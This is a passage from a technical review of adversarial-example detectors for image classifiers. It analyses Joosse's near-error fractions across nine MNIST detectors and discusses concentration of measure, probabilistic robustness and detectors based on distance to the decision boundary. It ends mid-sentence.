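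The 99.30% figure is similar to Joosse's near-false-positive fraction, since both count clean inputs that a small change can cause the detector to flag. But Joosse counts a flagged point only if the classifier classifies it correctly, while Chen and colleagues count every flagged point within the chosen distance.

In the one-dimensional example, the detector that flags everything above 1 has a near-false-positive fraction of 0/4. But at a radius of 0.3, the inputs 0.9 and 0.95 can both reach a flagged point, so half of the inputs fail if every flag within that radius counts as a failure. Joosse treats each of these flags as a success because it stops an error, while Chen and colleagues treat it as a failure because a better system would have given the right answer.

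The near-false-positive fraction therefore never exceeds the true share of inputs with any flagged point within the same radius. For CCAT at a radius of 0.02, the fraction is probably almost as high as that share, because digit classifiers seldom make an error after such a small change.

The robustness curve also uses two distances, one for flags and one for undetected errors, and counts an input only once if it has both. Joosse uses the same radius for both fractions and reports them separately, so a reader can tell whether a system fails by missing attacks or by raising false alarms. The curve, however, allows a system to flag large changes without penalty. A researcher can calculate the whole curve from each input's distances to the nearest flagged point and the nearest false negative. The near-false-positive fraction requires one more distance, to the nearest flagged point that the classifier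 gets right.

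## Do the near-error counts contradict test accuracy? Nine detectors compared

The near-false-negative and near-false-positive fractions are worth computing only if they provide information that a test set doesn't. Joosse checked this by scoring nine detectors both ways. The detectors that missed the fewest attacks in the test set tended to have undetected errors near the most inputs. He attributes this to overfitting, in which the detectors learned to recognize one attack at the expense of others. His figures also fit a simpler explanation, that the classifier has errors close to every input and only detectors that raise many false alarms catch any of them.

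### The classifier and the detectors

All nine detectors protect the same classifier, the digit network with 32 hidden nodes and 95.7% accuracy. Joosse added a random amount between 0 and 0.2 to every pixel of the MNIST images and used these noisy images to train and test both the classifier and the detectors.

He used three detector designs:

- **Linear support vector machine (SVM).** This is a simplified version of SafetyNet, a 2017 detector that first converts the classifier's late-layer values into a short code and then separates the codes with a curved boundary.
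- **Small network.** It has one hidden layer of ten nodes.
- **Large network.** It has two hidden layers of 32 nodes each.

The two networks resemble the detectors of Metzen and colleagues, but without the training those researchers proposed to make theirs harder to attack. Each design has three versions, one for the classifier's input pixels, one for its hidden values and one for its scores. The largest of the nine detectors has about 26,000 trainable parameters and the smallest has 11.

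Every detector was trained on the same attack, FGSM with a radius of 0.1. The training set contained 58,408 pairs, each a clean image and its attacked copy, selected in the same way as the 9,540 pairs in the test set.

To count near-errors, Joosse drew 200 images at random from the MNIST test set and used the same 200 for every detector. The solver searched within an L-infinity distance of 0.002 from each image. Every query finished within a minute, so the solver reached a result for every image.

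### The results

The table lists the detectors from the highest test accuracy to the lowest.

| Detector | Reads | Test accuracy | Attacks missed (of 9,540) | Clean images flagged (of 9,540) | Inputs near a false negative (of 200) | Inputs near a false positive (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | Pixels | 0.9999 | 2 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Small network | Pixels | 0.9983 | 33 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
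| Large network | Hidden values | 0.9785 | 222 | 189 | 196 | 7 |
| Small network | Hidden values | 0.9456 | 614 | 424 | 193 | 16 |
| Large network | Scores | 0.9295 | 569 | 776 | 192 | 16 |
| Linear SVM | Pixels | 0.8926 | 1,132 | 917 | 192 | 49 |
| Small network | Scores | 0.8772 | 1,086 | 1,257 | 183 | 34 |
| Linear SVM | Hidden values | 0.6992 | 3,249 | 2,491 | 116 | 95 |
| Linear SVM | Scores | 0.6219 | 3,384 | 3,831 | 175 | 38 |

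The most accurate detector made two mistakes on 19,080 test inputs, yet the solver found a false negative within 0.002 of each of the 200 images. The linear SVM on the hidden values made 5,740 mistakes on the same test set but had a false negative near only 116 images, the fewest of any detector.

In one example, the solver started from an image of a 6 and changed its pixels by at most 0.002. The two images look almost identical, but the classifier labeled the changed one a 7, and the large detector network on the hidden values did not flag it.

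On the test set, every design did best when it read the pixels and worst when it read the scores. This was unexpected, because Metzen et al. and SafetyNet had both recommended reading deeper layers. Joosse suggests that his classifier, with its single hidden layer, may be too simple to show the advantage they found.

### The two correlations

Pearson's correlation coefficient measures how closely pairs of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 for a perfect falling line to 1 for a perfect rising one. It would be positive here if the solver found false negatives near more inputs for detectors that missed more attacks in the test set. Joosse reports a coefficient of −0.804, which means that detectors that missed more test-set attacks tended to have false negatives near fewer inputs.

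The table is enough to check this. Let m be the number of attacks a detector missed and n the number of inputs near a false negative. Their averages over the nine detectors are 1,143.4 and 183, and the coefficient is

r = Σ(m − 1,143.4)(n − 183) / √(Σ(m − 1,143.4)² × Σ(n − 183)²)

= −219,825 / √(13,452,224 × 5,562) = −0.804.

The reversal doesn't depend on the linear SVM, which has 116 nearby false negatives and is far from the other detectors. Removing it makes the correlation stronger. The same calculation on the other eight detectors gives −61,119 / √(8,464,690 × 512), or about −0.93. With the two least accurate detectors both removed, the coefficient is still −0.87.

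The two methods agree better on false positives. The number of clean test images a detector flagged has a correlation of 0.673 with the number of inputs near a false positive. The linear SVM on the scores is the exception, and excluding it raises the correlation to 0.96.

That detector's result is hard to reconcile with the definition of the count, which includes every correctly classified clean image that the detector flags. The detector flagged 40.2% of the clean test images, or about 77 of the 200 at that rate, but the solver reported a false positive near only 38. A shortfall that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Joosse calls the result an outlier and doesn't explain it.

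### What nine related detectors can support

Nine detectors give only a rough estimate of a correlation. Even if they were independent, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.96 to −0.30 for the correlation of −0.804, and from about 0.02 to 0.92 for the correlation of 0.673.

The nine detectors are also far from independent. They share one classifier, one training attack and one set of 200 images, and they combine only three designs with three layers. Retraining the classifier from a different random start could shift all nine near-error counts together. The correlation holds for these nine detectors but may not hold for others.

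If the solver's results are right, the detector with an accuracy of 0.9999 is enough to show that near-perfect test accuracy doesn't guarantee few undetected errors close to clean inputs. This narrower conclusion doesn't depend on a correlation across the nine detectors.

Joosse concludes that the new fractions sometimes contradict the test results in how they rank the detectors. The underlying measurements are compatible, because the test set contains FGSM changes of 0.1 and the solver considers any change up to 0.002. A detector can catch nearly all of the FGSM changes and still miss some of the smaller changes near every image.

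### The overfitting explanation

Joosse argues that as the accurate detectors got better at recognizing FGSM examples, they got worse at recognizing others, including those the solver found. He suggests that larger detectors are more prone to this because they have more adjustable numbers. He recommends training on varied attacks, keeping detectors small and using the near-false-negative fraction to check for overfitting. Info Support, the company that hosted the project, gives the same explanation in its summary of the results.

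The large network trained on the pixels caught all but two of 9,540 attacks on images it had never seen, so it hasn't overfit in the usual sense of memorizing its training data and failing on new data. Any overfitting must be to the method of attack or to the size of its changes.

Bastani and colleagues found clearer evidence of overfitting to an attack, though in classifiers without detectors. After extra training on examples from an optimization attack, the number of test images found near an error with that attack fell by a quarter, but the number found with a linear program barely changed.

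The results after each round show the same pattern. Between the first and second rounds, the optimization attack's count fell from 1.02% to 0.99%, while the linear program's count rose from 6.89% to 6.97%. These changes are only three and eight images out of 10,000, but anyone using only the optimization attack would have seen steady progress.

Training on the linear program's examples lowered both counts. Bastani and colleagues conclude that this network learned to resist both kinds of example, while the other network had overfitted to the optimization attack. They criticize earlier work for training and testing with the same method, which can't reveal this overfitting.

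Their experiment supports a claim about overfitting better than the nine detectors do, because they varied the training attack and kept the starting network the same. Joosse trained every detector on FGSM at one radius and varied the design and the layer, so his experiment can't show what a different training attack would have changed.

Training on attacks doesn't always lead to overfitting either. Carlini and colleagues found that the proven nearest adversarial examples for their small digit network were about 12% closer to the original inputs than the ones an attack found, both before and after adversarial training with PGD. That gap should have grown if the network had only learned to block gradient attacks. PGD is a much stronger attack than FGSM, which may explain why the network gained general resistance.

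The solver's images come from a different method than the detectors' training examples, and their changes are also at most a fiftieth as large. A detector that learned to tell a change of 0.1 from no change would probably not flag a change of 0.002, whatever method produced it. Running FGSM at a radius of 0.002 would help separate the effects of method and size, because it would show whether the detectors also miss small changes made by the attack they were trained on.

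### How much the counts reflect the classifier

Every false negative is a misclassified point. Two detectors have a false negative within 0.002 of each of the 200 images, so the classifier misclassifies at least one point that close to every image. All nine detectors use the same classifier and images, so the count without any detector would be 200.

For each of the two most accurate detectors, 200 inputs have a false negative nearby and none have a false positive nearby. A program that never flagged anything would have the same counts, so the near-error counts give no evidence that these detectors flag anything within 0.002 of a clean image.

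A detector lowers the count only if it flags every misclassified point close to some image. One simple way is to flag the image and everything around it. Most detectors probably flag either all of such a small region or none of it. If so, the share of images with no nearby false negative should be close to the share of clean images that the detector flags. The comparison below uses the counts in the first table.

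| Detector | Reads | Clean test images flagged | Inputs with no false negative nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large network | Pixels | 0% | 0% |
| Small network | Pixels | 0% | 0% |
| Large network | Hidden values | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Small network | Hidden values | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Large network | Scores | 8.1% | 4.0% |
| Linear SVM | Pixels | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| Small network | Scores | 13.2% | 8.5% |
| Linear SVM | Hidden values | 26.1% | 42.0% |
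| Linear SVM | Scores | 40.2% | 12.5% |

The two shares differ by less than six percentage points for seven of the nine detectors. These seven detectors' near-false-negative counts seem to depend mostly on how often they flag clean images.

The negative correlation can also arise without any overfitting. Detectors that separate clean images from attacks poorly tend to both miss more attacks and flag more clean images, and across the nine detectors the two counts have a correlation of 0.97. An inaccurate detector therefore raises more false alarms, which also flag some of the classifier's nearby errors. Data from nine detectors aren't enough to distinguish this explanation from overfitting, but this one requires fewer assumptions.

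The linear SVM on the hidden values is a partial exception. It flagged 26% of clean test images, which would be about 52 of the 200, but 84 images had no false negative nearby. So for at least about 30 images, it must have let the clean image pass and flagged every misclassified point around it, as a good detector should.

It is still a poor detector. It missed a third of the FGSM attacks and had false positives near 95 images, more than any other detector. Under robust risk with detection, which counts both nearby false negatives and flagged clean images, it would fail on between 58% and 84% of inputs, while each of the other eight would fail on at least 87%.

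Joosse left open why all nine detectors had false negatives near more inputs than false positives, even though three of them made more false positives than false negatives on the test set. The classifier's errors may also explain this. With this classifier, a detector that flags nothing has false negatives near 200 inputs and false positives near none, and the false-negative count falls only where a detector flags something. Detectors that flag little near clean images will therefore always show this imbalance.

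### An unexplained gap with other digit classifiers

The claim that every image has a misclassified point within 0.002 is surprising in itself. Carlini and colleagues studied a similarly small digit network, and in the 38 searches that finished, the nearest adversarial examples were about 0.04 away on average. Over all 90 searches, including those that ran out of time, the closest example found was 0.061 away on average.

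Each of those searches looked for one chosen wrong class, but a false negative can belong to any wrong class. The nearest error in any class must be at least as close as the nearest one in a chosen class, so the two results aren't directly comparable. However, the difference is a factor of about twenty, and it would have to hold for every image.

Bosman and colleagues allow any wrong class, so their measurements don't have this limitation. Across their 12 ordinarily trained MNIST networks, the average provably safe radius for correctly classified test images ranged from 0.027 to 0.068. On ten of the 12 networks, every test image they checked was safe at 0.003 or more. On Joosse's classifier, no image appears to be safe even at 0.002.

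His classifier has only one hidden layer and learned from noisy images, but neither difference obviously explains such a large gap. The noise makes the result more puzzling, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that the gap between the scores of the right class and a wrong class depends on all 784 pixels with weights of equal size w:

- The most harmful change of 0.002 per pixel shifts the gap by 784 × 0.002 × w, or about 1.57w.
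- Noise spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 has a standard deviation of 0.058 per pixel. Random changes partly cancel, so the noise typically shifts the gap by √784 × 0.058 × w, or about 1.62w.

The random noise therefore has about as much effect as the worst possible change of 0.002. With unequal weights, the worst change has even less effect relative to the noise. If a change of 0.002 could cause an error on every image, new random noise should often change the classifier's answer too. Yet the classifier gets 95.7% of noisy images right. This calculation doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because a ReLU network isn't linear over the whole range of the noise.

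The gap is unexplained. The classifier may really be this fragile, or the queries may not have represented it exactly. Running the solver's images through the original classifier and detector would help explain the gap. So would attacking the classifier alone with PGD at a radius of 0.002, which should succeed on many of the 200 images if they all have errors that close. Both checks are quick, and neither needs a solver.

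If the classifier is as fragile as the near-error counts imply, the comparison of the nine detectors covers an extreme case in which none had much chance, and their ranking could differ with a sturdier classifier. The ranking may also change if the counts are too high.

### No replication on larger data

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the nine-detector comparison, either on MNIST or on a larger dataset. Joosse proposed repeating it on CIFAR-10, with stronger and more varied training attacks, better detectors and other distances. A replication could also include several classifiers, some trained to resist attacks, and report the count without a detector for each.

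In the nearest related work, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022) replaced the single built-in "adversarial" class described in the previous section with several detection classes, and tested the resulting networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They count an input as verified if they can prove that every point within the radius gets either the right class or a detection class. A verified input has no false negative within that radius, so the share of unverified inputs is an upper limit on the near-false-negative fraction.

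Using several detection classes instead of one raised the verified share by more than five percentage points on CIFAR-10 and more than two on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, four detection classes did better than one, but ten did worse than one until the researchers penalized the network for leaving classes unused. Without the penalty, several classes learned to catch the same attacks. A larger detector can therefore do worse for reasons other than overfitting to an attack.

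These networks also suggest that a detector on MNIST need not have a false negative near every image. At an L-infinity radius of 0.4, two hundred times the radius in the nine-detector comparison, a PGD attack on the best network succeeded on only 3.91% of images, though a better attack might succeed on more. The difference is probably mainly due to training, since Baharlouei and colleagues trained the classifier and detector together to withstand every change within a radius, while Joosse added detectors to an ordinary classifier.

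Their study doesn't test whether the two rankings conflict, because it doesn't compare separate detectors trained on one fixed attack. The evidence that a detector with better test accuracy can have more nearby false negatives still comes from one small classifier and 200 images.

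## Does an undetected error nearby mean that such errors are common?

With 784 pixels, most inputs can lie close to a region of errors that random inputs almost never hit. Joosse suggests using the near-error fractions to measure how sparse a detector's errors are, because rare errors should be close to few inputs. That reasoning is roughly right on a line or a flat map, where a small region has few neighbours, but it can fail badly in an input space with hundreds of dimensions.

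### Existence and amount

The near-false-negative fraction depends only on whether each input has a false negative near it, so an input with one nearby false negative counts as much as an input with many.

The frequency of false negatives is a different quantity, and it has a local and a global definition. The local frequency is the probability that a random change within the radius turns a given input into a false negative. The global frequency is the probability that an unaltered input is a false negative.

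A high near-false-negative fraction doesn't show that false negatives are common among clean inputs, but a low one does show that they are rare. An unaltered false negative counts as being near itself, so the fraction is never smaller than the global probability of a false negative.

### A one-in-a-million error that 80% of inputs can reach

Suppose an input consists of 784 independent numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that an input is a false negative exactly when its numbers add up to more than 133. The boundary of the false-negative region is then a flat surface at the same angle to all 784 axes.

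The sum has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √784 = 28. A sum of 133 is 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, so only about one input in a million is a false negative.

An attacker who may change each number by up to 0.2 can raise all of them and add 784 × 0.2 = 156.8 to the sum. The attacker can therefore move any input with a sum above 133 − 156.8 = −23.8 into the region. That threshold is 0.85 standard deviations below the mean, so about 80% of inputs are above it. The near-false-negative fraction is therefore about 80%, although only one input in a million is a false negative.

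The number of dimensions matters because random variations partly cancel when summed, while the attacker's changes all add up. With n numbers, the standard deviation of the sum grows as √n, but the most an attacker can add grows as n. The attacker can therefore move the sum by up to 0.2 × √n standard deviations. In each row below, the region starts 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, so its probability is always one in a million.

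| Numbers per input | Attacker's reach, in standard deviations | Inputs that can reach the region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.0003% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 400 | 4 | 23% |
| 784 | 5.6 | 80% |
| 3,072 | 11.1 | Over 99.9999% |

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If an input has a sum of 0 and each number changes by a random amount between −0.2 and 0.2, the sum typically moves by about 3, far less than the 133 needed to reach the region. The chance of reaching it is less than 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰. Averaged over all inputs, such changes raise the share of false negatives only from about 1.0 to 1.2 in a million.

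### The direction of the boundary matters

The 80% depends on the tilt. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, give the distance from an input x to a region with a flat boundary. If the region is where w·x + b ≤ 0, the L-infinity distance from any x outside it is

(w·x + b) / (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

If w has length 1 and its 784 weights are equal in size, each has size 1/28 and the denominator is 28. If the region depends on a single coordinate, the denominator is 1, so the same attacker can move an input only 1/28 as far toward it. When such a region has a probability of one in a million, only 2.7 inputs in a million are close enough for the attacker to reach it. Prescott and colleagues prove that, for these normally distributed inputs and the L-infinity distance, no region of equal probability has fewer inputs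 nearby.

A detector that misses fewer errors can therefore have a higher near-false-negative fraction than one that misses more. Suppose detector A's false negatives are the inputs whose first number exceeds 2.33, and detector B's are those in the tilted region.

| Detector | Unaltered inputs that are false negatives | Inputs with a false negative within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1.7% |
| B | 0.0001% | 80% |

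Detector A has ten thousand times as many false negatives as detector B, but far fewer inputs are close to a false negative. B is therefore the better choice for someone worried about accidents, and A for someone worried about attackers.

### Results that hold for any error region

Tilt makes no difference under the L2 distance. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, for independent standard normal inputs, a region with a flat boundary has the fewest inputs near it among all regions of equal probability. At least 80% of inputs are therefore within an L2 distance of 5.6 of any one-in-a-million region, whatever its shape. A typical input in the example has length 28, so this distance is about a fifth of the input's length. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure.

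In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the effect in a trained network. Each input was a point on one of two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network had to tell which sphere the point was on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones.

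The researchers then ran PGD from random points and kept each altered point on its original sphere, so its true class couldn't change. They found errors at an average L2 distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit for any classifier on this task. If its error rate on the inner sphere is μ, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations. With 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in 10 million, so making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the limit.

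The theorem assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere and that the classifier makes some errors there. A simpler network trained on unlimited data made no errors, so it had no adversarial examples on the spheres. In separate runs with fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors either.

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, proved a similar result for an attacker who flips bits in n-bit strings, where every string is equally likely. If a classifier gets 1% of strings wrong, the attacker can raise its error rate to 50% by flipping about 1.17√n bits per string, and to 99% by flipping about 2.34√n. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is 117 and 234 flips, or 1.2% and 2.3% of the bits.

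### What counts as an error after a change

Diochnos and colleagues found that researchers used three definitions of a successful attack. Each compares the classifier's answer on the altered input with something different:

- **Error region:** the true class of the altered input.
- **Prediction change:** the classifier's own answer on the clean input.
- **Corrupted instance:** the true class of the clean input.

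The near-false-negative fraction uses the corrupted-instance definition and also requires that the detector miss the error. Adversarial frequency uses the prediction-change definition. All three definitions agree if the classifier labels the clean input correctly and the perturbation is too small to alter the true class.

Otherwise, the three definitions can disagree widely. Suppose the true rule is that four particular bits must all be 1, and a program has learned a rule that requires 20. Changing the program's answer takes about ten flips on average, but five are always enough to produce a real error. Conversely, a perfect classifier has no error region, yet an attacker who turns a 4 into a genuine 9 still succeeds under the other two definitions.

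The concentration theorems above use the error-region definition, so they apply to near-error counts only at radii where the true class stays the same. Joosse's radius of 0.002 easily meets that condition, but the large changes in some of the theorems might not.

### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, provide the best support for linking nearby errors to common ones. They added normally distributed noise to an image and measured how often the classifier failed. If the boundary is flat, the noise has standard deviation σ per pixel and the failure rate is μ, the L2 distance from the image to the nearest error is

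d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ).

For example, if the failure rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a typical noisy copy is about 5.5 from the original, or 24 times as far. In three dimensions, a typical copy would be only 0.17 away, closer than the error.

The researchers compared this prediction with the nearest errors that PGD found for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For most images, the two were close. A nearby error in these classifiers usually meant that errors were fairly common, but in noise much larger than the attacker's change.

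The formula is only approximate. For one ImageNet photograph, it predicted an error of a particular class at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. Another attack found an error of a different class at only 0.024. An adversarially trained MNIST classifier did not fit the pattern at all, because training had made it more resistant to small changes but no more accurate in noise.

Joosse's classifier may be another exception. It classifies most noisy images correctly, although the solver's results imply that there is an error within 0.002 of every image the solver checked. If those results are correct, the nearby errors may form thin regions that noise seldom hits.

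The isoperimetric inequality applies to any set of points, including a detector's false negatives, although Ford and colleagues tested classifiers without detectors. If 1% of the noisy copies of an image at σ = 0.1 are false negatives, at least half of those copies have a false negative within an L2 distance of 0.23. A tester could establish this by sampling noisy copies, without an attack or a solver. A low rate of false negatives among the noisy copies would not show that the nearest false negative is far away.

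### Real images don't have to behave like the example

Pixels in real images are neither independent nor equally variable, so the theorems may not apply to these images. Diochnos and colleagues state that their bounds don't cover distributions that generate images.

Gilmer and colleagues tested this on MNIST by constructing artificial error regions with flat boundaries. One region, in a direction in which digit images vary a lot, contained 1% of images and was at an average L2 distance of 6.59. Another, in a direction in which they vary little, contained only 0.01% of images but was at an average distance of 0.084. The rarer errors were nearly 80 times closer, so on MNIST a shorter distance to errors does not imply that they are more common. An ordinary trained network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance of 1.3, so its errors were much closer than they had to be at that error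 rate.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) developed a general test of whether concentration makes nearby errors unavoidable. They searched for a region that contains a given share of images but has as few other images as possible within the radius. If concentration does make nearby errors unavoidable, every region with that share of images will have many others within the radius. Prescott and colleagues later improved the search by using regions with flat boundaries.

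| Dataset and L-infinity radius | Mahloujifar and colleagues: in the region → within the radius | Prescott and colleagues: in the region → within the radius |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.15% → 7.24% | 1.25% → 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5.94% → 18.13% | 5.22% → 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5.28% → 28.83% | 5.19% → 7.34% |

The newer figures are more informative because any search can miss the best region. On simulated normal data, where the correct answer was 25.95%, the newer method gave 26.37% and the older one gave 89.75%.

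A CIFAR-10 classifier that gets about 5% of images wrong could therefore have an error within 8/255 of only about 6% of images. Trained classifiers do far worse. One trained on attacks against itself got 12.70% of clean images wrong and 52.96% wrong under attack at that radius. Concentration can't explain most of that gap, although nobody has shown that a network could learn to place its errors near so few images. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, likewise treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

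For image data, the fraction of images near an error depends heavily on where the errors are as well as how many there are. Rare errors can be close to most images, but they don't have to be.

### Estimating the probability of failure

A tester who wants to know the amount can estimate it directly. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, define a score s(x) that is at least 0 when a network breaks a chosen property and negative otherwise. They also choose a distribution p of inputs, such as all equally likely changes within a radius. The measure is the probability of a violation:

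I = Pr[s(X) ≥ 0], where X is drawn from p.

Their experiments don't include detectors, but the definition can cover them. Let m(x) be the highest wrong-class score minus the right-class score, a(x) the detector's score, and t the threshold above which the detector flags an input. Then s(x) = min(m(x), t − a(x)) is at least 0 only when the classifier is wrong (or tied) and the detector doesn't flag the input.

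Simple random sampling needs far too many samples when failures are rare. Webb and colleagues instead use adaptive multi-level splitting, which approaches the failure region in stages:

1. Draw a large sample from p, such as 10,000 altered inputs, and compute s for each.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among them becomes the new level.
3. Copy the survivors until the sample is back to full size. Move each copy at random many times, rejecting any move that takes it below the level.
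4. Repeat until the level reaches 0, then multiply together the shares that survived each stage.

If a tenth of the samples survive each of six stages and 30% of the final samples break the property, the estimate is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or three in 10 million.

Webb and colleagues tested their method on a small collision-prediction network with 500 properties. A verifier had shown that 172 of these could be violated. The method found violations of all 172 and of none of the other 328. Simple sampling missed eight of the 172 even with 10 billion samples, and it took about three minutes per property, while their method took three seconds. The method also ran on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where each estimate took five to fifteen minutes.

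The probability of an error can distinguish systems even when they all have an error near every image. Two of Joosse's detectors had a false negative near every image, so their counts don't show whether one missed a larger share of the surrounding changes. In another experiment, Webb and colleagues trained an MNIST network to resist changes of up to 0.1. Its failure probability at a radius of 0.3 began to rise again after about 20 rounds of training.

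### Work on probabilistic robustness

Researchers now use "probabilistic robustness" to mean the probability that a random change leaves the answer correct. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) defines it as 1 minus Webb and colleagues' failure probability. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for probabilistic robustness, calls the measure more practical than worst-case robustness because many applications need only keep the risk below an acceptable level. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies it to medical images. Zhao's review of the field, *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), discusses how to use such estimates in safety cases for whole systems.

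Some researchers also train networks to withstand all but a small share of input changes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents this as a compromise between ordinary training, which does not account for rare failures, and adversarial training, which aims to guard against every change but can reduce accuracy.

*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) objects that a finite sample cannot verify a limit on the failure probability, but can only support one with some level of confidence. For example, if 3,000 random changes cause no failures, the failure probability is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. Averaging such results over many inputs adds another layer of probability, which makes the guarantee hard to interpret.

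Proofs can replace some of this sampling. *PROVEN* (2018) derives limits on the probability of failure from the same calculations that existing verifiers use for worst-case proofs. On MNIST and CIFAR networks, accepting a guarantee that holds with at least 99.99% probability instead of certainty increased certified robustness by up to about 75%.

The choice of distribution is a harder problem. Take the input with a sum of 0 in the 784-number example. If each number changes independently by up to 0.2, the chance of a false negative is below 1 in 10⁵⁰⁰. If all the numbers rise or fall together by one random amount within the same radius of 0.2, as pixels might when the lighting changes, the chance is about 8%. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a cautious estimate for when the tester doesn't know the distribution.

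### Who or what is producing the changes

Sensor noise and poor lighting change inputs without targeting the detector's weaknesses, so an operator concerned only with such accidental changes needs the probability of failure under realistic conditions. At one false negative per million inputs, a system that handles 10 million inputs a day would let through about ten errors a day. The near-false-negative fraction of 80% doesn't help to predict that number. Similarly, honest users trigger false alarms at the false positive rate, and the near-false-positive fraction matters mainly when someone is trying to trigger them.

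The tiny chance of reaching the region at random offers no protection against an attacker who can search for it. In the 784-number example, a single gradient step that raises every number by 0.2 reaches the region from 80% of inputs. The splitting method could also miss the region, because it stops and returns zero once its estimate falls below a chosen minimum. In one experiment, Webb and colleagues set this minimum at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is still far larger than the probability in the example. They acknowledge that against an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are.

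Diochnos and colleagues point out that an error can also exist without being practical to find. This objection barely applies to Joosse's counts if the solver's answers are correct, because the solver found each false negative within a minute, and anyone with a copy of the classifier and detector could do the same.

Many attackers don't have a copy of the system and can make only a limited number of attempts. If they choose changes at random and each has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 0.1% after 1,000 attempts and 63% after a million. Most attackers will do better than random guessing, for instance by preparing the attack on a similar classifier, so the failure probability under random changes tends to underestimate the risk they pose. The near-false-negative fraction tends to overestimate it, because it assumes that attackers find every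 error within reach.

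## Does a detector recognise attacks, or only closeness to the decision boundary?

Many attacks stop as soon as the classifier's answer changes, which leaves the altered input just past the decision boundary. A detector can catch these inputs by flagging everything near the boundary, even if it responds to nothing else about an attack. Such a detector may miss inputs from an attack that continues until the classifier is confident in the wrong answer, and it may flag clean inputs that lie near the boundary. Both risks depend on what "near" means, and researchers use the word in three senses.

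### Three meanings of "near the boundary"

- The input distance is the smallest change to the input that alters the classifier's answer. Bastani and colleagues call it pointwise robustness.
- The probability gap is the difference between the classifier's two highest class probabilities. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) use this meaning in *ADDMU*, a study of detectors for altered text.
- The true-label distance is the smallest change that alters the right answer, regardless of the classifier's answer. Kindermans and Staats (2022) measure it in *When adversarial examples are excusable*.

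An input can be close to a boundary by one measure and far by another. Suppose a classifier takes a single number x and gives class A a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(k(x − 1))) and class B the rest. Its answer changes at x = 1 for any positive k, so an input of 0.9 always has an input distance of 0.1. But the probability gap at 0.9 is 0.05 if k is 1, and more than 0.999 if k is 100. If A is the right answer for every number up to 5, the same input has a true-label distance of 4.1.

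An adversarial example made from a correctly classified input always has a small input distance, because a change of at most ε restores the correct classification. It can still have a large probability gap and a large true-label distance.

### Boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turn input distance into a measure of the classifier. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Robust error, which Tramèr calls robust risk, is the share of inputs with a misclassified point within ε. The two are related as follows:

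robust error = clean error + boundary error

An input that the classifier gets wrong counts towards the clean error. If the classifier gets an input right but gets some point within ε of it wrong, its answer changes within that distance, so the input counts towards the boundary error. No input counts towards both, so the two shares can be added together.

In the earlier one-dimensional example, the classifier is wrong above 1. If the clean inputs are 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.05 and the radius is 0.2, then 1.05 is a clean error, while 0.9 and 0.95 are classified correctly but lie within 0.2 of the boundary. The clean error is therefore 1/5, the boundary error is 2/5, and the robust error is their sum, 3/5, which equals the adversarial frequency in this example.

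Even a classifier with no clean error can have a boundary error of 100%. The paper illustrates this with a line divided into stripes of width ε, where the true class alternates from one stripe to the next, so every input is within ε of a stripe of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary error on this line, but it gets half of the inputs wrong.

Like Tramèr's slow detector, any detector that flags inputs near the boundary rejects some clean inputs that the classifier gets right. If it flags everything within ε of the boundary, the share of clean inputs that are correctly classified but rejected equals the boundary error. In the striped example, it would reject every clean input, even though the classifier is perfect.

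### A detector that measures input distance on purpose

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that cost in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*. They use the margin, which is the gap between the highest class score and the next. The simpler of their two detectors processes an image z as follows:

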